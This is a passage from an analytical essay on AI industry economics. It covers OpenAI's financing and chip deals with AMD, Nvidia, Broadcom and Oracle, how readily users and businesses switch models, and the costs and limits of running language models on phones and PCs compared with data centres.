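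Promises on this scale also put suppliers at risk. Oracle has to pay its lenders whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle. On 4 December 2026, when the report of flat revenue came out, shares in CoreWeave fell 12 percent. Nvidia's fell 8 percent, though Jensen Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before also worried investors.

The market for chips would determine who has the stronger position in a renegotiation. During a shortage, Oracle could lease the space to another developer, so OpenAI would have to pay what it promised. If computing became plentiful, OpenAI's contracted prices would be above the market, but its suppliers would have no other tenants and might accept a lower price rather than leave the buildings empty. In early December, The Information was already reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips.

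### AMD's shares and the charge of circular funding

AMD's contract is the most unusual. It gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives them in stages as it installs AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of them $600. At that price the shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. If AMD charged $28 billion a gigawatt, the most that a rival with 80 percent of Nvidia's output could charge by the earlier calculation, the shares would be worth 57 percent of what OpenAI paid AMD.

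AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, since they would own about 9 percent less of the company. Even so, AMD's shares rose 24 percent from about $165 on the day of the announcement, adding more than $60 billion to the company's value. A large developer's decision to use AMD's chips is evidence to other buyers that the software works. That evidence is worth much more to AMD than to Nvidia, which doesn't need it. This could reasonably explain why AMD gave shares away to win OpenAI as a customer.

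In September 2025 Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. It ended up buying $30 billion of shares in February 2026, in a round that also included commitments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. The round had grown to $122 billion when it closed in March, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*.

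Critics object that suppliers are paying for their own sales. The essay *AI Models Are the New Rebar* notes that Amazon's and Nvidia's investments came with purchases of computing from the two companies. It calls this ordinary vendor financing, but raises the question of how much of the demand would exist without it.

If OpenAI has revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and uses up another $45 billion of cash, customers will pay for about 44 percent of its spending and investors for the rest. Amazon and Nvidia together promised to invest $80 billion, nearly the $85 billion that OpenAI expects to use up in 2026 and 2027, although $35 billion of Amazon's part depended on conditions. Some of OpenAI's revenue also comes from its investors. Quartz (2026) reports that SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid $303 million, together 9 percent of its revenue.

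OpenAI could not have bought as much computing without this money. The arrangement also gives suppliers a reason to keep OpenAI going, which strengthens its bargaining position, but the help may stop all at once. Dina reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a further $20 billion round in December and that it has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive. A source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would give it time.

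### OpenAI's own chip

Under the contract with Broadcom, OpenAI designs an accelerator, which Broadcom develops and supplies in racks with its own networking equipment. The plan was to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

OpenAI is large enough for a custom chip to pay off. With the assumptions used earlier for custom chips, a design that cost $5 billion and produced 65 percent of the output of Nvidia's chips would break even at 3.3 gigawatts, a third of the 10 gigawatts OpenAI has planned. At 80 percent, the saving would be $12.5 billion a gigawatt, or $125 billion in total. OpenAI also knows exactly what its chip has to run, and demand from ChatGPT's users could keep it in use all day.

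OpenAI's first chip may fall short of the roughly 63 percent of an Nvidia chip's output that it needs to break even. If a new Nvidia chip disappoints, OpenAI can buy another company's, but it would bear the whole loss on a failed chip of its own.

OpenAI also does not have the money for the contract. Each gigawatt would cost $18 billion for equipment and $20 billion for the site. The total for 10 gigawatts would be $380 billion, most of which OpenAI would have to borrow. It would avoid part of Nvidia's margin but pay interest to Broadcom, a cloud company or a bank.

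### How easily customers leave

This spending makes sense only if customers stay. People who expect them to stay cite the information ChatGPT has about its users, which a rival would lack at first. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, and some users have linked it to their email and files.

The effort of moving a user's information to another assistant matters more than the value of the information. Suppose a user thinks another assistant is worth $2 a month more to her, or $24 a year. If she values her time at $15 an hour and needs two hours to tell it about her work and family, switching costs her $30, so she'll stay. If she can copy her memories across in ten minutes, switching costs $2.50 and she has good reason to do it. Anthropic and Google both introduced tools for this in 2026, so memory alone does less to keep users than it appears to.

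Habit seems to keep many people using ChatGPT. In late February 2026 many Americans deleted it in protest at OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. ChatGPT still averaged 905 million weekly users that quarter, slightly more than OpenAI had announced in February. People can also start using a second assistant without giving up the first. Gemini and ChatGPT each gained at least 350 million users in the year to autumn 2026, and many people were probably counted in both gains.

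Businesses are less loyal. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* argues that a company can change the model behind its software by editing two lines of code, because almost every developer accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The exception is models the company has fine-tuned, which it can't move. Switching also requires work that the two-line edit leaves out, since the company has to test the new model on its own tasks and get it past the security department. The essay also cites a figure from Perplexity that its largest business customers use 30 models on average. Perplexity sells access to many models and its customers chose it for that variety, so the figure is weak evidence about other firms.

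OpenAI's results in the autumn are better evidence. The Journal's sources blamed the flat revenue largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and said customers had not increased their spending. Forlini cites OpenRouter usage data showing Google's newest model gaining share. Yet ChatGPT had just added 200 million weekly users. A disappointing model seems to have cost OpenAI business spending within weeks, while the public kept coming to ChatGPT.

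Businesses now bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra, so the company increasingly depends on the customers who compare models most carefully. Users who stay with ChatGPT out of habit bring in much less. If ChatGPT earned even a quarter as much advertising revenue from each search-like question as Google does, those questions would bring in about $13 billion a year, a quarter of OpenAI's current revenue.

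## Running models on the device instead of in the data centre

Each free ChatGPT user costs OpenAI roughly $6 a year because every question goes to a data centre. With local inference, the model runs on the user's own phone or computer. The user has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity, so an extra answer costs the service almost nothing. This could move money from cloud companies and their suppliers to device owners, but only for questions that a phone or laptop can answer well.

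### What an extra answer costs

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on an iPhone 16 Pro. The phone drew 9.5 watts for about 37 seconds per question, or roughly 0.1 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a thousand answers cost the owner about 1.5 cents in electricity. A thousand short answers from a data centre cost about 75 cents, by the earlier estimate for a rack of Nvidia chips that is busy a third of the time, but they come from a far better model.

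App makers can save more because they pay a model developer's list price. In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026), a thousand short requests about sensor readings used $0.00064 of electricity on a laptop graphics chip and cost $0.086 from the cheapest cloud model. Almog, whose company offers a toolkit for running models on phones, argues in *Run an LLM and Whisper on the Phone, With No Server Bill* (2026) that most AI features in mobile apps don't need a cloud model.

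A company like Apple would save little by answering short questions on the device. Answering ten a day in a data centre costs less than $3 per user per year, or about $1.4 billion a year for 500 million users. That is more than Apple reportedly pays Google for Gemini, but only about 0.3 percent of Apple's revenue.

Local answers are also cheap only if the device already has enough memory. At the hypothetical price of $13.33 a gigabyte used earlier, 8 more gigabytes would add $107 to the cost of a phone. The same money would buy about 140,000 short answers from a data centre, enough for ten a day for 39 years. Requests with 128,000-token prompts cost about 40 times as much, so at that rate the extra memory would pay for itself in about a year, but phones are worst at these requests.

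### Memory, speed and battery

The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters (another word for weights) and the number of bits that store each one:

**memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Three billion parameters at 4 bits need 1.5 gigabytes, and 70 billion need 35. The processor has to read the weights again for every token it writes, which limits its speed:

**most tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model**

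The iPhone 16 Pro can read about 60 gigabytes a second from its memory, and Apple's M4 Max computer chip can read 546. The table gives upper limits that real software does not reach.

| Model | Memory needed | Limit on the iPhone (tokens a second) | Limit on the M4 Max (tokens a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 40 | 364 |
| 4 billion, 4 bits | 2 GB | 30 | 273 |
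| 27 billion, 4 bits | 13.5 GB | does not fit | 40 |
| 70 billion, 4 bits | 35 GB | does not fit | 16 |

An app on an 8-gigabyte phone can rely on only about 2 gigabytes of memory before the system may shut it down, according to Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), written by an engineer who works on models for phones. A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would fill that memory, leaving no room for the conversation. Memory has become so expensive that Google's Pixel 11 Pro has less of it than the Pixel 10 Pro.

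One way round the limit is to store each parameter in fewer bits. The start-up PrismML shrank a 27-billion-parameter model from 54 gigabytes to 3.9, about 1.2 bits per parameter. The smaller model kept most of its skill in mathematics and coding but became noticeably worse at recalling facts, recognising images and using outside tools, according to InternetUA's *ШІ на смартфоні iPhone без хмари* (2026). Apple was reportedly in talks with PrismML in July (Chawake, 2026, *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone*).

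To save working memory, Apple keeps most of its larger on-device model in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photographs. The model has 20 billion parameters, which would take up 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the software loads between 1 and 4 billion of them to suit each request. Flash is too slow to load new parameters for every token, so the model selects them when it processes the prompt and changes them only occasionally while it generates text.

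Battery life and heat also limit on-device models. An iPhone 16 Pro battery holds about 14 watt-hours, so about 140 answers at 0.1 watt-hours each would empty it. The small model drew 9.5 watts, close to the chip's peak of about 12, and a phone has no fan, so it has to slow down if it gets too hot. *As We May Search* (2026) found that, on an Apple laptop chip, a local answer used 47 times as much of the device's energy as an answer from a server.

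Total energy use, including the server's, depends mainly on the size of the model. *As We May Search* used a model with 7 billion parameters and estimated that answering remotely took at least 14 times as much total energy as answering on the device. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) ran much larger models on a Mac Studio and found that it used at least 3.7 times as much energy per question as the cloud. The Mac answers one person at a time, while a data centre serves many at once.

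### The Intelligence per Watt study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues asked how many ordinary questions a local model could answer. They collected about a million questions, roughly half from real ChatGPT conversations and half from reasoning problems, plus two sets of exam questions. They ran more than 20 local models, none using more than 20 billion parameters at a time, and tested hardware from Apple's M4 Max to Nvidia's data-centre chips. Reasoning answers had to match a known solution. For the chat questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the local model did at least as well as Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

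At least one of the local models succeeded on 88.7 percent of the questions. This is an upper limit, since a real system would have to know in advance which model to ask. The best local combination reached 23.2 percent in 2023 and 48.7 percent in 2024. The best single model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, reached 71.3 percent on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7.

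Part of this progress came from allowing more memory. The 2023 test used a graphics card with 24 gigabytes, while the 2025 model needs about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The iPhone was limited to a model with 4 billion parameters, which answered 38 percent of a sample of the questions correctly. A phone is therefore much further from the headline figure than an expensive Mac is.

The chat scores probably overstate the quality of the local models too. GPT-OSS-120B matched or beat the reference answer on 89 percent of the chat questions, while GPT-5, one of the strongest models on sale at the time, did so on only 82 percent. It seems more likely that the judge missed some of what people pay for than that a model on a Mac was better than GPT-5 at conversation. Local models also solved only about 41 percent of the reasoning problems in architecture and engineering.

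The study also simulated a day of 80 million questions, with software sending each one to a local model or to a large model in a data centre. Software that chose correctly 80 percent of the time cut cost by 59 percent and energy use by 64 percent. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, and a cloud company can also send easy questions to a small model in its own data centre. It would keep the customer and could serve many people at once on the same chips. In a separate test, a data-centre chip achieved 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it answered 64 questions together as when it answered one at a time.

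### Longer tasks

Tests based on single questions don't cover agents, which read files, use tools and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of 245 agent tasks. A model running on a Mac was only about two points less accurate than the same model on data-centre chips, but took about 11 times as long. Because both used the same model, the test provides little evidence about devices that have to use a smaller one.

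*OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, did make that comparison. When the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with a 9-billion-parameter model inside existing personal assistants, accuracy fell by 25 to 39 percentage points. They then had a large cloud model study the failures and propose changes to the local assistant's instructions, tools and settings, or to the model itself. The system kept a change only if it improved results on separate test tasks. The finished assistants ran entirely on the device and came within 3.2 points of the best cloud model on average across eight sets of tasks.

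*OpenJarvis* is the best evidence for local agents so far, and suggests that much of the gap with cloud models comes from software written for those models. However, its 800-fold cost reduction excludes hardware and electricity. The tuning also suited particular kinds of task, while a general assistant has to handle requests it wasn't tuned for.

*AgBench* (Han, Saikumar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 60 tasks without this kind of tuning. It compared DeepSeek V4 Flash in the cloud with a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer that had Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card.

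| Where the model ran | Tasks finished, one at a time | Tasks finished, eight at once |
|---|---|---|
| On the computer | 35 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| In the cloud | 50 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

The local model did nearly as well as the cloud model on some work, such as calculations, but finished only 4 of 12 difficult programming and system tasks, while the cloud model finished 11. On tasks that every set-up completed, the local model took 7 minutes on average, compared with 2 for the cloud model. Limited memory explains much of the collapse when eight tasks ran at once. At 6 bits per parameter, the model takes about 20 of the card's 32 gigabytes, and the eight tasks share the rest for their conversations. Repeat runs differed by up to six tasks, much less than these gaps.

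A local agent that did the work and got advice from the cloud finished 44 tasks, but its cloud bill was higher than that of the cloud agent alone. It sent fewer tokens to the cloud, but more of them were of the expensive kinds. The clearest benefit was privacy, since the cloud received 22 percent of the sensitive items in the tasks instead of 76 percent.

### What phones and PCs run in late 2026

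On iPhones, a 3-billion-parameter model handles lighter text requests, and the newest devices use a 20-billion-parameter model for voices and dictation. Harder requests go to Apple's servers, and the hardest go to Google's data centres. What users get also depends on their device (WinBuzzer, *How Apple Uses Google Gemini Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute*, 2026).

Apple's own tests suggest that its server models are improving faster than its on-device models. Graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter on-device model on 46 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 23 percent. For the main server model, the figures were 65 and 9 percent.

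Apps can call the on-device model for free through Apple's tools. Apple also lets small developers with fewer than 2 million downloads use its server models at no charge. Apple can afford this because it earns commissions on what apps sell. Apps that use these models have less reason to buy tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Google has built Gemini Nano, its smallest model, into some Android phones since late 2023, and apps can share the system's copy. Owners can also install models themselves. *iPhoneから自宅パソコンの高性能AIを使ってみる、スマホの限界を超える活用術* (2026), a column on the Japanese site ケータイ Watch, describes running one on a Pixel 8a and later using an iPhone to access a stronger model on a home computer.

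Since 2024, Microsoft has marketed PCs that can run AI models on the device under the label Copilot+ PC, which requires at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a dedicated AI processor. These PCs run small models for features such as translated captions. Gaming PCs can run much more capable models. In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier on standard tests. The lag may be longer in real use, because developers often tune small models for those tests.

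### Most requests or most computing

Supporters of local inference can argue that if local models keep trailing the best ones by about a year, much of what people now ask a data centre to do will soon run on a good laptop, and later perhaps on a phone. Local models also work without a connection and keep private data on the device. Many requests, such as tidying up a dictated message, gain nothing from a better model.

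But a large share of requests can account for only a small share of computing. The table assumes that 80 percent of requests move to devices and shows results for different amounts of computing per remaining request.

| Computing per remaining request, compared with one that moved | Share of computing that leaves the data centre |
|---|---|
| The same | 80% |
| 5 times as much | 44% |
| 40 times as much | 9% |

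If token use keeps growing tenfold a year, moving 80 percent of the computing from data centres to devices would delay the growth in demand for data centres by about eight months, and moving 9 percent would delay it by about two weeks.

The remaining requests probably need much more computing, since they include the 128,000-token prompts of coding agents. The OpenRouter data also showed that users tend to move to better models as they appear, so a local model that matches last year's best may not satisfy the people who spend the most. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a shorter delay when counting open models of any size, but the largest of those also need a data centre.

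Devices will most likely handle a majority of simple requests, while data centres keep most of the computing and nearly all of the revenue. This would change if tuned local agents worked as well in daily use as they did in *OpenJarvis*, because people could leave a home computer working overnight, when its slowness matters less.

### Who gains

If most requests run on the device, the company that controls the operating system gains more than an app maker does. Apple can reserve memory for one model that every app shares, while OpenAI would have to persuade people to download several gigabytes and then stay within the system's limits. OpenAI would like to answer its free users' questions on their phones, but Apple and Google decide whether it can.

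Phone-chip designers such as Qualcomm, which supplies many Android phone makers, should gain if AI persuades people to buy better phones, but that has not happened yet. Qualcomm's phone-chip revenue fell 26 percent to $5.1 billion in the quarter to September 2026, and 13 percent to $24.1 billion over its financial year, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026). Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time* attributes the decline to a slump in the smartphone market, which expensive memory has made worse.

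Qualcomm has a great deal to gain from AI on phones, but it is also seeking growth in data centres. It has agreed to work with Amazon on several generations of data-centre products, and aims for $5 billion of data-centre revenue in its 2027 financial year. That would more than replace the roughly $3.6 billion of phone-chip revenue it lost in 2026.

Even a boom in local AI might help Qualcomm less than the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which can sell to both phone makers and data centres. A faster processor does little for a phone that spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so the money would go first to more and faster memory. Local inference also uses memory less efficiently. In the earlier example, 500 gigabytes of weights served about 870 people at once, or less than 0.6 gigabytes each, while 2 gigabytes on a phone serve one person and sit idle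 for most of the day.

If demand keeps moving to larger models and longer tasks, Nvidia, the cloud companies and the leading model developers keep the revenue from the expensive work. Apple and Google would still choose which data centres their phones' built-in assistants use. But Apple's server costs would grow with every long task, and it would have to pass those costs on to customers. It has begun to do this by giving subscribers to its paid iCloud plans more use of Siri AI.
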